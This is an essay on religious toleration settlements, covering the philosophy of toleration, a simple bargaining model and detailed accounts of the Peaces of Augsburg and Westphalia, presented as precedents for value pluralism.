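# Religious toleration settlements and human-rights limits on sovereignty as precedents for value pluralism

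## The problem of living beside practices one judges gravely wrong

A toleration settlement is a set of rules, agreed or imposed, under which groups with opposed religious or moral views stop fighting over them. European rulers made the best-known ones in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, after the Reformation had split western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches, each of which thought the other was leading souls to damnation. Some settlements divided territory between the faiths, while others protected a minority living under a ruler of the opposing faith. Since the Second World War, states have approached the same problem differently, by signing human-rights treaties that restrict what a government may do to the people in its own territory, whatever the government's religion or ideology.

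Both traditions bear on value pluralism, in which people hold opposed views about how to live and no one view prevails. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the political philosopher John Rawls called this a permanent feature of modern democracies, since only oppressive state power could keep a whole society agreed on one doctrine. An obvious response is to let each group run its own share of the world, but one group may regard what another does with its share as a catastrophe. This problem is several centuries old, and it arises on a far larger scale in proposals such as the one in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where groups with different moral views take different galaxies.

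### Toleration and its puzzle

Toleration means choosing not to suppress a practice one judges wrong, though one could try to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry, the philosopher Rainer Forst divides it into three components. The objection component is the judgment that the practice is wrong or bad; without it, a person is merely indifferent or approves. The acceptance component is a set of reasons for leaving the practice alone. These reasons outweigh the objection without cancelling it, so a Protestant magistrate who lets Catholics hear Mass at home can still think the Mass idolatrous. The rejection component is the point at which the case against a practice becomes stronger than the reasons for tolerating it.

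This scheme does not determine where the limit falls. Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that the reasons have to come from elsewhere, such as a religion, a theory of rights, or fear of war. He is also wary of the popular rule that only the intolerant forfeit toleration, because people have so often called a group "intolerant" out of their own one-sidedness.

In the first chapter of Heyd's *Toleration* (1996), a volume of conference papers, the English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that toleration is "required only for the intolerable". People who are indifferent to their neighbours' beliefs have no need of it. The need arises when one group thinks another "blasphemously, disastrously, obscenely wrong", which is also when people are least inclined to be tolerant, since they would have to find reasons to accept something they abhor.

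Williams thought the puzzle had a narrow solution. A person can without contradiction think a way of life deeply wrong and still want it left alone, provided she values the other believer's autonomy (his standing to work out his own convictions) rather than the survival of the belief. But this persuades only people who prize autonomy, and the groups liberals find hardest to tolerate mostly do not. Williams therefore preferred to rest the practice of toleration on a mixture of scepticism about fanatics, a sense of the misery that intolerance brings, and enough power to remind extreme groups that they will have to settle for coexistence.

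Philosophers disagree about whether restraint out of fear counts as toleration. In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, Williams argued that someone who holds back because the balance of power is too delicate to disturb does not have a tolerant attitude, which on his account requires believing that the other person has a right to be free of constraint. Forst does count such restraint as toleration, under a "coexistence conception" in which roughly equal groups strike a mutual bargain. He distinguishes this from a "permission conception", in which a ruler or majority lets a minority live by its beliefs so long as the minority accepts its lower place. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Williams allowed that a practice can be tolerant without a tolerant attitude behind it, and a peace treaty is first of all a practice. How long the practice lasts without the attitude matters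 more for the history.

### Modus vivendi and overlapping consensus

Rawls supplied the usual vocabulary for this. A modus vivendi is a peace each side keeps only because, given the present balance of power, it would lose too much by breaking it. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Prudent negotiators draft the terms so that both states know neither would gain by violating them, and each knows the other knows this. Each state complies out of self-interest, which includes wanting a reputation for keeping treaties, but is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

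An overlapping consensus is agreement on common rules that each side endorses for its own moral reasons. Rawls's model case has three parties. The first holds a religious doctrine whose account of faith leads to toleration. The second follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider theory, but thinks that the political values of a constitutional democracy normally outweigh whatever competes with them. All three accept the same principles, and none regards them as a concession to the others.

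Rawls distinguished the two kinds of peace by asking whether a party would go on supporting the rules if it became dominant. The Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century fail this test. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have dropped toleration once it became dominant. The test is awkward to apply to the past because it concerns what people would do. If power never shifted under a settlement, a historian can infer rather little from its survival about which kind of peace it was, and hardly more from what a group professed while it was weak.

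Rawls later suggested that a modus vivendi could grow into something firmer, as people who accept liberal principles to end a conflict gradually stop checking them against their creeds and become attached to them. In *Establishing Toleration*, Dees (1999) argued that this account made the change look too easy. His main example was the French religious peace of 1598. In his account, each side ranked a wary truce above a peace in which both valued toleration for itself, because the deeper peace meant giving up the duty to win the whole country for the true faith. This is worse than a prisoners' dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Institutions that punish cheating can help in a prisoners' dilemma, but they cannot bring people to a peace that neither side wants. Dees thought that something like a conversion was necessary, though perhaps a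 modest one. A believer could still hope that everyone would adopt his faith, so long as he gave up every means except persuasion. Dees thought that such conversions do happen, but that nobody can plan them.

### Sovereignty, rights floors and exit rights

Dividing territory between hostile groups also requires the idea of sovereignty, which is a ruler's or state's authority over its territory, recognised by outsiders and free of their command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* defines it as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to be obeyed, not just the power to compel. Sovereignty can cover some matters and not others. For example, European Union member states govern their own defence but make trade policy together with EU authorities.

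The territorial part of sovereignty causes trouble because a sovereign has authority over the people who live inside its borders, and borders seldom enclose only people who agree. Almost any division of land therefore leaves internal minorities, meaning people who are subject to a self-governing unit's practices and may object to them. Some are dissenters, and others are children, who never chose to be there. Outsiders' objections are often about these people. Williams writes in his chapter in Heyd that one of the strongest motives for interference is the belief that another group's elders are keeping its young, and perhaps its women, from enlightenment.

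A rights floor changes a practice by requiring every self-governing unit to give everyone within it a short list of protections, whatever the unit's own values. An exit right instead gives people the legal and practical ability to leave a territory or community whose rules they reject. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* describes two camps of liberals who disagree about how much an exit right can achieve alone. Those who base their liberalism on autonomy hold that a way of life that limits women's education and careers is wrong, and that the state should, other things being equal, intervene. Those who base it on toleration tend to see no wrong for the state to correct as long as people can leave.

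The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies heavily on the right of exit. He pictures a "liberal archipelago" of communities, each sovereign in enforcing its worldview on its own territory, with freedom of conscience resting on the freedom to join and to leave. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) share his aim but argue that his theory fails to protect conscience adequately. The right of exit might fall short, for example, for a woman with no money, little schooling and no relatives outside her community, who can scarcely use it and might lose her children if she did.

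Floors also raise difficulties, which get worse as the list of requirements grows. In Heyd, the philosopher Moshe Halbertal objects to forcing communities to raise their children as "rational choosers", since this imposes one idea of the good life on people who do not hold it. Much of the literature treats the matter as a choice between protecting the minority from the majority and protecting members from their own minority. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that the choice looks so stark only because scholars have ignored the state's own part in making women and girls vulnerable inside such groups. If so, part of the remedy is for the state to change its own conduct, and a dispute over the group's self-government may be irrelevant.

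### A numerical illustration

A calculation with invented figures shows how a division of territory can fail even when both sides are rational and war is wasteful. Groups A and B each hold half of a resource, such as land, that totals 1. A values its own half at +1 per unit and what B does with the other half at −k per unit, so k measures how bad A thinks B's practices are. War would waste a fraction c of the total, and each side would have a 1/2 chance of winning all the rest.

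The split is worth 0.5 − 0.5k to A. War gives A an even chance of 1 − c or −k(1 − c), for an expected value of (1 − c)(0.5 − 0.5k). If k is below 1, both values are positive and A prefers the split. If k is above 1, both are negative, and the factor 1 − c brings the value of war closer to zero. A then prefers war, because it destroys resources that B would misuse. With k = 3 and c = 0.2, for example, the split is worth −1 to A and war is worth −0.8.

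A well-known result about war does not apply to the example above, because A does not experience the destruction as a cost. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that when war is costly to both sides and the thing in dispute is divisible, there is always some division that both prefer to fighting. For example, if two people can either agree on how to share $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better under any agreement that gives each of them more than $30.

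Even then, only the equal split is ruled out. If B does not care what A does, a border that gives A between 0.55 and 0.60 of the total still leaves both better off than war. That range has a width of c/(1 + k), so it narrows as A's horror grows, and at k = 9 it is only 0.02. If B abhors A's practices as strongly as A abhors B's, no border leaves both better off than war. With k = 3 on both sides, the two groups' values add up to −2 wherever the border runs, so at least one group must get −1 or worse, whereas each would get −0.8 from war.

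A rights floor lowers k instead. If B gives up the practices that A finds worst, and this cuts k to 0.5, the equal split becomes worth 0.25 to A. B is again indifferent to how A uses its half. If the floor removes a share d of the value of B's own half, B gets 0.5(1 − d) from the split, compared with 0.4 from war, so it accepts when d is below 0.2. B would prefer no floor, but agrees because A would otherwise attack.

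| Outcome (k = 3, c = 0.2) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no floor | −1 | 0.5 |
| War | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Equal split, with a floor that cuts k to 0.5 and costs B a tenth (d = 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Bargains like this can still fail, for reasons that Fearon set out. One is that parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. B cannot observe k, so A can win a longer list of protections by exaggerating its horror. Another is that parties may be unable to commit to the agreement. In the last row of the table, B gets 0.45 by complying, while fighting is worth 0.8 times its chance of winning, so B does better by breaking the agreement once that chance rises above about 56 percent. A floor that rests on this arithmetic alone is therefore a modus vivendi. Powell (2006) emphasizes this second problem, arguing that acceptable bargains generally exist but that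 large, rapid shifts in power stop the parties from trusting them.

The example's most obvious omission is the deaths a war would bring. If A counts those deaths as a loss of more than 0.2 on the same scale, A keeps to the equal split even with k at 3. The example also makes the two sides equally strong, whereas a weak group in the real world may get no floor however deep its horror, because it cannot threaten anyone. The sums also leave out the people living in B's share. The 0.5 is what the half is worth to whoever governs it, but a slave or a persecuted dissenter living there might value it far below zero. Finally, k does not depend on who is right. A persecutor's horror at heresy and an abolitionist's horror at slavery could enter the formula as the same number, though hardly anyone now would want both to get their way.

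### Questions to ask of a settlement

The theory and the gaps in the arithmetic suggest what to look for in an actual settlement.

- Who was party to it? Rulers could sign on behalf of subjects who had no say.
- Who had no place in it? This covers rival groups that the parties refused to recognise as well as internal minorities.
- What did the floor protect, if there was one?
- Who enforced it? The parties might do so themselves, out of fear of each other, or a court or an outside power might do it for them.
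- Who could leave, and what did leaving cost them?
- How did the settlement end or change? The years after a shift in power are the most telling, because a party that could then have broken the rules had to decide whether it still wanted them.

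## The Peace of Augsburg, 1555: one religion for each territory

The Holy Roman Empire covered most of German-speaking Europe in the sixteenth century. It consisted of several hundred principalities, church lands and self-governing cities under an elected emperor, who shared power with the princes in an assembly called the Diet. The Peace of Augsburg, which the Diet concluded on 25 September 1555, let most of the Empire's rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. Subjects who could not accept their ruler's choice could sell their property and leave.

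Two wars preceded the Peace of Augsburg. The Catholic emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Lutheran princes in 1547 but could not make their lands Catholic again. In 1552 another group of princes turned on him with French help and forced him into a truce at Passau. Charles refused to take responsibility for a peace that recognised the Lutherans, as Kohnle notes in *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*. His brother Ferdinand, who negotiated the peace, accepted that recognition to avoid more fighting.

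### Heresy as a public danger

Neither side thought of worship as a private preference. Catholics believed that Lutheran pastors were not validly ordained and so could not absolve sins, which left their congregations to face God's judgment unabsolved. Luther's 1537 articles of belief called the Mass the greatest abomination in the papal church, because he thought priests were claiming to repeat a sacrifice that Christ had made once for all. Many on both sides also believed that God punished whole communities with plague, famine or Turkish armies for allowing false worship.

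The historian Peter Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, adds that people wanted a single religious truth as the basis of law and politics. They saw toleration as "a licence to serve the devil" and believed it put the tolerant person's salvation at risk. Most European kings therefore imposed one version of Christianity, which made dissenters potential rebels. After 1552 no emperor was strong enough to do that in Germany.

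The negotiators at Augsburg avoided the problem by leaving doctrine aside. In the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, translated by the historian David Luebke, Ferdinand wrote that Diets had drawn up religious truces for more than thirty years, yet the estates (the rulers and cities with a place in the Diet) had only grown more mistrustful. The quarrel over doctrine was too large to settle in the time they had, so they postponed it and made peace first. A Catholic bishop could agree to this and still think that the Lutheran prince next door was damning his subjects. In Forst's terms, the objection component remained, and the main reason for acceptance was fear of ruin.

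### What the treaty provided

In *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* (German History in Documents and Images), the Catholic estates promised not to make war on Lutheran estates over religion, or to force them from it "against their conscience, knowledge, and will". The Lutheran estates promised to leave the Catholic ones alone in return. These promises protected the ruler's conscience, and Luebke points out that the agreement did not grant toleration to individuals. In 1586 Joachim Stephani, a law professor at Greifswald, summed up the principle as *cuius regio, eius religio* (whoever rules the land decides its religion). Section 23 also barred a prince from drawing another ruler's subjects to his own faith or protecting them against their lord, so Lutheran princes gave up any claim to rescue Lutherans across the border.

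Section 24 gave ordinary people the right to leave with their families and sell their property, once they had paid any tax arrears and a "reasonable sum" for release from serfdom. Lords kept their customary claims over serfs, so the poorest had the weakest right. The section covers only subjects who wish to go, but rulers also treated it as authority to expel people who would not conform. In the 1580s Julius Echter, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, made his Lutheran subjects choose between conforming and leaving. A family that left could lose its land and its trade. Even so, leaving was far milder than the death penalty that older law prescribed for heretics, and in such a patchwork of small states a friendly territory was often only a few days' walk away.

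The hardest bargaining was over church lands. Bishops and abbots, elected by senior clergy, ruled about a seventh of the Empire as princes. Under section 18, the "ecclesiastical reservation", a prince-bishop who left the Catholic faith had to give up his office, lands and income at once, and the clergy would choose a Catholic to replace him. A duke who converted could change his duchy's religion too, but a bishop who converted kept only his honour. The two sides never agreed to this rule, and Ferdinand recorded their disagreement in the clause itself before decreeing the rule on the emperor's authority.

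A good deal of power depended on the reservation. Seven electors chose the emperor, and three of them were archbishops. The rulers of Saxony, Brandenburg and the Palatinate were all Protestant soon after 1555, so the conversion of one archbishop would have given Protestants a majority. Protestant families also wanted access to the church lands, where the nobility had long placed younger sons and unmarried daughters. They feared, rightly in Wilson's view, that Catholics would always outvote them in imperial institutions if these lands stayed Catholic. The reservation guarded against a sudden shift in power, which on Powell's account makes bargains hard to trust, but it did so by making the Catholic advantage permanent.

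In return, Ferdinand gave the Lutherans a concession in a separate declaration, signed on 24 September, the day before the treaty (Europäische Religionsfrieden Digital, *Declaratio Ferdinandea (24. September 1555)*, 2013). It protected knights, towns and communes that lived under church princes but had long practised Lutheranism openly. No one was to force them to give up their faith before a final reunion of the churches. The declaration gave one kind of internal minority a modest minimum of rights, but it was legally weak. The treaty voided any declaration that conflicted with it, and Ferdinand's only answer was that the clergy had agreed to exempt this one.

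Another exception covered the free imperial cities, which were subject only to the emperor. Where Catholics and Lutherans already both practised their faiths in such a city, section 27 required each group to leave the other's worship and property alone. They had to share streets and sometimes a town council. In a thesis comparing Augsburg, Cologne and Nuremberg, Szepesi argues that historians have undervalued this clause by dwelling on its long-term failures.

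Section 17 excluded everyone else from the peace. This included the Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and whom an imperial law of 1529 had already condemned to death. On a plain reading, it also included the Calvinists, or Reformed, who had little presence in Germany in 1555.

### How the peace came apart

For about a generation, the estates mostly argued over the treaty instead of fighting over it. They disagreed on a few points where each side had a usable legal case.

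| Point in dispute | Catholic position | Protestant position |
|---|---|---|
| Bishops who turned Protestant | They lost their lands, because Ferdinand had validly decreed it | Lutherans had never consented to the rule, and clergy who had themselves converted could elect a Protestant |
| Monasteries that Lutheran rulers seized after 1552 | The treaty pardoned only earlier seizures, so rulers had to return them | A ruler's power over religion extended to the monasteries in his land |
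| Lutherans living under church princes | Ferdinand's declaration was void, because the treaty barred contrary declarations | It was valid, because the clergy had agreed to exempt it |
| Calvinist princes | The treaty excluded them | Calvinists held that they accepted the Lutheran confession of faith, in a version its author had revised in 1540 |

Ferdinand's declaration mattered most to Lutherans in places like Fulda, where the ruling abbot began pressing his subjects to return to Catholicism in the early 1570s. Protestant princes found no solid legal ground for stopping him until the spring of 1574, when the declaration turned up in the Saxon chancery, more than eighteen years after Ferdinand had signed it. Emperor Maximilian II declined to confirm it, and the church princes continued their efforts to restore Catholicism.

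Calvinism, meanwhile, spread through the conversion of rulers. Frederick III, the Elector Palatine, took his lands into the Reformed church in the early 1560s. At the Diet of 1566 the emperor wanted to exclude him from the peace, but the Lutheran princes refused to help condemn a fellow Protestant, although they disliked his theology. His subjects had to become Lutheran again under his son, and Reformed once more after 1583. Other rulers also converted, including the elector of Brandenburg in 1613. Because the treaty might not cover Calvinist princes, they had less reason than Lutherans to trust it. Later Electors Palatine led the Protestants who were readiest to confront the emperor.

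Whether the ecclesiastical reservation was enforced depended on local military force. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, announced that he had become a Protestant, and he soon married and tried to keep his lands. If he had succeeded, Protestants would have held four of the seven electoral votes. The pope deposed him, the cathedral clergy elected a Bavarian prince in his place, and Bavarian and Spanish troops drove Gebhard out in the Cologne War. Lutheran Saxony did not fight for him. In northern Germany, where Catholics had no such army at hand, Protestant "administrators" went on running bishoprics such as Magdeburg and Bremen.

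Disputes over these northern bishoprics then helped to stall the courts. The Diet of 1555 had admitted Lutheran judges to the Imperial Chamber Court, which heard disputes between estates, and a committee of estates reviewed its judgments. In 1588 the administrator of Magdeburg was due to join that committee. Catholics would not accept him as a lawful prince, so the committee did not meet, and appeals piled up. A substitute body took over the work, but in 1601 the Elector Palatine and his allies walked out to stop it from upholding orders to return four monasteries. More cases went instead to the Aulic Council. The emperor appointed its judges, and Protestants increasingly regarded them as partisan.

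The Aulic Council's handling of Donauwörth, a small imperial city on the Danube, seemed to prove them right. In 1606 Lutherans there attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city in 1607 and sent the Catholic duke Maximilian of Bavaria to enforce the sentence, although the Lutheran duke of Württemberg would normally have done so in that region. Maximilian occupied the city, kept it as security for his expenses and made it Catholic. At the next Diet, in 1608, Catholics demanded the return of disputed church property as a condition of renewing the Peace, and the Palatine party walked out. Protestant princes formed an armed alliance, the Union, that year, and Catholic princes responded by forming the League in 1609.

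The Thirty Years War began in Bohemia in 1618, and by 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II had beaten all his main opponents. That March he issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to hand back the church property they had taken since 1552, including Magdeburg, Bremen, other bishoprics and hundreds of monasteries. The edict also rejected the declaration of 1555 and confirmed the exclusion of Calvinists. A Rostock printer published it as *Abtruck Einer Käyserlichen Declaration*, an imperial "declaration" on the ecclesiastical reservation and the resulting restitution. Ferdinand was thus claiming to apply the Peace of Augsburg. He had enough of a legal case to make that claim, and for once he had enough soldiers to impose his reading. The edict alarmed even Lutheran Saxony, which had supported him earlier in the war but joined the invading Swedes in 1631. Ferdinand suspended the edict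 in 1635.

### A truce or a badly drafted bargain

Older historians judged the Peace harshly. A. W. Ward, in *The Empire under Ferdinand I and Maximilian II*, called it "palpably incomplete and far from sincere" and thought it had never pretended to be more than a truce. This is only partly fair to the text. The estates did say the arrangement would last until the churches reunited, but in section 25 they also agreed that it would stay in force if every attempt at reunion failed. Unlike a normal truce, it therefore had no end date that any party could bring about alone.

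Wilson rejects the idea that the treaty merely postponed an inevitable war. He points out that the 63 years from 1555 to 1618 were the longest period of peace in modern German history until 2008. The Empire had nothing comparable to the repeated civil wars in France in the same decades, or to the massacre of St Bartholomew in 1572, when Catholics murdered at least 10,000 Protestants. Wilson also doubts that the war of 1618 was mainly about religion. Most Lutheran princes tried to stay neutral or backed the Catholic emperor, and the revolt in Bohemia began after the Habsburgs, the emperor's family, started reserving new court and military posts there for Catholics. Axel Gotthard, in his foreword to Whaley's *Das Heilige Römische Reich Deutscher Nation und seine Territorien* (2018), calls it a confessional war, but he too thinks the Peace of Augsburg was ahead of its time.

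The treaty was only one reason the peace lasted so long. Wilson describes Habsburg emperors who were short of money and needed taxes to defend Hungary against the Ottomans, so they granted religious concessions to largely Protestant nobles in return for the taxes. An emperor in that position could hardly have started a religious war in Germany, even if he had wanted one. In Joachim Whaley's history, the chapter divisions have the estates managing the peace until about 1585, the consensus cracking after that, and paralysis from 1603. These dates suggest another influence. By 1585 most of the men who had fought in the wars before 1555 were dead or old, and their successors may have been less afraid of another war.

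Wilson calls the treaty's treatment of church lands "deliberately ambiguous", a way of reconciling Lutherans to the Peace. Without that ambiguity, one side would probably have refused to agree, and there would have been no treaty. A stronger objection is that the treaty left disputes over its meaning to courts that stopped working once the two sides stopped trusting each other. It also had no procedure for admitting a third church, which mattered a great deal once an elector belonged to one. In 1648, the Peace of Westphalia included the Calvinists and restricted what rulers could do to religious minorities.

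Rawls's test of dominance is easier to apply here than usual, because the balance of power did shift. Ferdinand II became dominant in the 1620s and used his position to take back as much as he could justify by stretching the wording of 1555. He did not abolish the Lutherans' legal standing, perhaps because he had partly accepted the settlement, or only because he still needed Saxony. No Lutheran ever held comparable power over the whole Empire, but Lutheran princes went on seizing monasteries after 1552, which suggests how one might have used it.

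## The Peace of Westphalia, 1648: limits on what rulers could do to religious minorities

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War in the Holy Roman Empire through two treaties signed on 24 October 1648. The emperor made peace with France in the Treaty of Münster and with Sweden in the Treaty of Osnabrück. The religious terms are in the Osnabrück treaty, mostly in its fifth article. These terms renewed the Peace of Augsburg but removed much of the power that rulers had held under it over their subjects' religion.

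Under the Peace of Westphalia, rulers kept the right to determine religion in their lands, but a reference date in 1624 limited what they could do with it, as the legal historian Heinhard Steiger explains in *Concrete Peace and General Order*. People often describe 1648 instead as the moment when every ruler won the right to impose a religion. *The Peace of Westphalia* (Library of Congress, 2017) states that princes could choose their territory's religion and force their subjects to conform, then lists the protections for minorities as qualifications. Those protections cover so many people that the general statement is mostly untrue. *German History in Documents and Images* goes nearly as far in the opposite direction, stating that rulers lost the right to make subjects choose between conforming and leaving. But section 36 of Article V still provides for a subject whose lord orders him to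 emigrate.

### The reference year

The negotiators settled most disputes over church property by leaving each bishopric, abbey or monastery with whoever had held it on 1 January 1624. Worship followed a looser rule. Lutheran subjects of a Catholic ruler kept any public or private services they had held at any time in 1624, with or without a written privilege, and Catholics under Lutheran rulers had equivalent protection. If soldiers had closed a village's Lutheran church in the autumn of 1624, the villagers could reopen it by proving they had worshipped there that spring.

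The parties bargained for a long time over the year because the war had changed the ownership of so many churches. Sweden asked for 1618, before the fighting began. The emperor had used 1627 in his 1635 peace with most of the German princes, and had promised to respect the 1627 arrangement for only forty years. Saxony proposed 1624. Choosing that year undid the Edict of Restitution of 1629 but left Catholics with most of the disputed church lands in the south and west. Article XVII also barred anyone from citing the edict against the treaty.

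The historian Konrad Repgen points out in *Negotiating the Peace of Westphalia* that no Protestant theology could justify letting a date decide which church prevailed in a territory, so Protestants could accept it only as an emergency measure. Accepting it was even harder for Catholics, because church law forbade giving up bishoprics to Protestant princes. But an arbitrary date was probably useful. The two sides could not even agree whether the Peace of Augsburg was a contract, as the Lutherans held, or a law, as the Catholics did, and Repgen notes that nearly everything else depended on the answer. A date turned many of their disputes into questions about documents and witnesses, and neither side had to admit that the other's claim had been just.

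The rule also meant that a prince could still convert, but could no longer change the religion of his territory's churches. Rulers' conversions, which had caused alarm before the war, therefore mattered much less after 1648. When Augustus the Strong, the elector of Saxony, became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. The peace also extended the ecclesiastical reservation of 1555, under which Catholic bishops who turned Lutheran lost their office, to Lutheran bishops who turned Catholic.

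### Subjects who had no worship in 1624

The 1624 reference date protected only what people already had in that year. Section 34 covered Catholics under Lutheran rulers and Lutherans under Catholic ones who had held no services of their own in 1624, or who changed their religion after the peace. Rulers had to ensure that they were "patiently tolerated" and had "liberty of conscience". They could pray at home, attend public services in a neighbouring territory as often as they liked, and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad or hire private tutors. They owed their ruler obedience in everything else.

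Section 35 added protections in daily life. Rulers could not exclude religious minorities from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or almshouses, deny them burial in the churchyard, or let them be charged more than the usual price for a funeral. These details suggest how officials and neighbours had been making life impossible for dissenters without formally persecuting them. A Lutheran weaver who could pray at home but not join the weavers' guild would soon have had to move.

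The Peace of Westphalia guaranteed religious minorities a minimum set of rights, well beyond those in the Peace of Augsburg, which had given most dissenters only the right to leave. It did not protect free argument about religion and law. Section 50 required magistrates to stop anyone from preaching, teaching or writing against the religious peace.

The treaty also strengthened the right to emigrate. Emigrants could sell their property or leave relatives to manage it, and could return without a passport to collect debts or pursue lawsuits. According to German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, serfs gained the right to emigrate only in 1648; until then, they had needed their lords' permission. Section 37 set minimum notice periods so that a ruler could not use the right to emigrate to expel people suddenly.

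| Position of the subject | Worship the treaty protected | Minimum time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Had public or private worship in 1624 | The same as in 1624 | The ruler could not require it |
| Had no worship in 1624 and already held another faith than the ruler's at the time of the peace | Private, at home, and public across the border | Five years |
| Changed faith after the peace | Private, at home, and public across the border | Three years |
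| Belonged to none of the three recognised churches | None | None |

The middle rows contain a contradiction that the treaty never resolved. It is hard to see why rulers who had to tolerate these people patiently could also order them to leave. A tolerant prince could rely on section 34 and a hostile one on section 36, but nobody could lawfully force these people to convert.

### Calvinists, mixed cities and a shared bishopric

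Article VII gave the Calvinists, or Reformed, the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans, which closed the most dangerous gap in the Peace of Augsburg. The elector of Saxony, a Lutheran, protested to the end. Lutherans and Calvinists then agreed on their own rules for subjects of one faith under a ruler of the other. Such a ruler could appoint court preachers of his own faith and let a community adopt it voluntarily and at its own expense, but he had to leave the existing churches, schools and universities alone. The negotiators were thinking particularly of Brandenburg, whose Calvinist elector was about to acquire more Lutheran lands.

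The same article provided that the Empire would accept or tolerate no other religion. Some rulers still sheltered Anabaptists, but a ruler could also expel them without breaking the treaty.

In four cities, Augsburg, Dinkelsbühl, Biberach and Ravensburg, the negotiators divided political power as well as churches. Catholics and Lutherans received equal shares of council seats and other public offices, so neither group could use the town government against the other. This treated the two churches equally but not individual citizens. In Augsburg, where Protestants were a large majority, each Catholic citizen had far more political weight than each Protestant. The arrangement reduced the Protestants' power to give Catholics a security that majority voting could not have provided.

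In the bishopric of Osnabrück, Catholic bishops were to alternate with Protestant princes from the family of the dukes of Brunswick-Lüneburg. The negotiators gave the dukes, who were Lutherans, this share in the bishopric as compensation for several territories they had hoped to acquire. During a Protestant's reign, the archbishop of Cologne supervised the Catholic clergy. In 1764, when it was a Protestant's turn, King George III of Britain, who belonged to the family, obtained the post for his six-month-old son Frederick. Inhabitants could tolerate a bishop of the other faith because the reference year determined which church each parish had. The alternation lasted until the bishopric was abolished in 1803.

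### A veto in the Diet and guarantors abroad

Catholics kept their majority in the colleges of electors and princes after 1648, so Protestants still had reason to fear being outvoted. Section 52 therefore took religious disputes out of majority voting. When the estates divided along religious lines, Catholics and Protestants would debate and vote as separate bodies, and only an agreement between the two could bind the Diet. Lawyers called this procedure *itio in partes*, or "going into parts". Repgen notes the irony that a majority of estates ended majority decisions on religion by adopting the religious terms over the objections of weaker Catholic estates.

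The veto's obvious weakness was that Section 52 applied it to religion and to "all other affairs" in which the estates could not act as one body, and nobody had defined these. Catholics held that both sides must agree that a question was religious, but the Protestant view that either body could decide this for itself eventually prevailed. The Protestants formally used the procedure only four times, in 1727, 1758, 1761 and 1764, though they threatened it more often. By then Prussia dominated the Protestant body and was using the veto mainly to obstruct the Habsburgs rather than to protect religious minorities, and under Frederick II this paralysed the Diet.

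The treaty, the *Instrumentum Pacis Osnabrugensis*, also rebalanced the courts. It provided for fifty judges in the Imperial Chamber Court, 26 nominated by the emperor and Catholic estates and 24 by Protestant estates. Two of the court's four presidents had to be Protestants. When a Catholic and a Protestant estate were in dispute, equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant judges would hear the case, both in this court and in the emperor's own Aulic Council. The estates rarely paid for anything near fifty judges.

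Article XVII obliged every party to the treaty to defend it against anyone, regardless of religion. A wronged party first had to seek a friendly settlement or a legal remedy. If that failed for three years, the others had to help it "with word and deed". As parties, France and Sweden became guarantors of the Empire's religious constitution. Sweden also took German lands and a seat in the Diet. Steiger concludes that because the religious terms were part of an international treaty, the emperor and the Diet could not change them alone, and so were not completely sovereign over the Empire's internal affairs.

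France and Sweden were unreliable guarantors of the peace. French troops spread Catholic worship in the Rhineland during the war of 1688 to 1697. In the Treaty of Ryswick, which ended the war, France insisted that this worship continue in the places it was returning, contrary to the 1648 rules. Sweden had lost most of its power by 1721. The two countries invoked the guarantee together in 1757 to join Austria in a war against Prussia, which had invaded Saxony, but their other reasons for fighting had little to do with religion.

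### The Habsburg lands and the pope's protest

The biggest exception covered the Habsburg emperor's own hereditary lands, including Austria, Bohemia and Moravia. In the early 1620s Ferdinand II had crushed the largely Protestant nobility there, and he and his son then made the population Catholic. The imperial envoy Maximilian von Trauttmansdorff repeatedly told the negotiators that the emperor would sooner lose his throne and his life than accept a reference year for these lands. He conceded a few protections for three Silesian duchies, the city of Breslau and the nobles of Lower Austria. Elsewhere in these lands, Protestants had no right to worship. Exiles could return if they obeyed the local laws, which meant living as Catholics, and most did not recover their confiscated estates.

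Bavaria obtained a similar exemption for the Upper Palatinate, which it had taken during the war, through what Repgen calls a veiled clause. The largest Catholic powers thus remained free to deal with their own Protestants as they wished. Sweden and the Protestant princes gave up these Protestants in return for terms they could defend elsewhere. Forcing the emperor to agree would have taken several more years of war, and a longer war probably would not have helped the Austrian Protestants much.

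Pope Innocent X condemned the religious terms as "null, void, invalid, iniquitous, unjust, damnable" in a document dated November 1648 and made public in 1650. His envoy had opposed every concession for years. The drafters had expected this, and section 1 of Article V voided in advance any protest by clergy or laymen, inside or outside the Empire. Catholic princes also hired theologians to defend their decision to sign. Repgen treats that decision as a real struggle of conscience, in which the answer depended on whether one thought the compromise was unavoidable. Catholic rulers kept to most of the settlement, and no state is known to have relied on the pope's protest to escape it.

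### The Palatinate, 1719

The Palatinate had been Germany's leading Calvinist state until a Catholic branch of its ruling family inherited it in 1685. In 1719 the elector, Karl Philipp, banned the Heidelberg Catechism, the standard statement of Reformed doctrine, whose text calls the Mass an accursed idolatry. He also seized the nave of Heidelberg's Church of the Holy Ghost. Calvinists had worshipped in the nave and Catholics in the choir, with a wall between them, but the elector wanted the whole church for Catholic worship.

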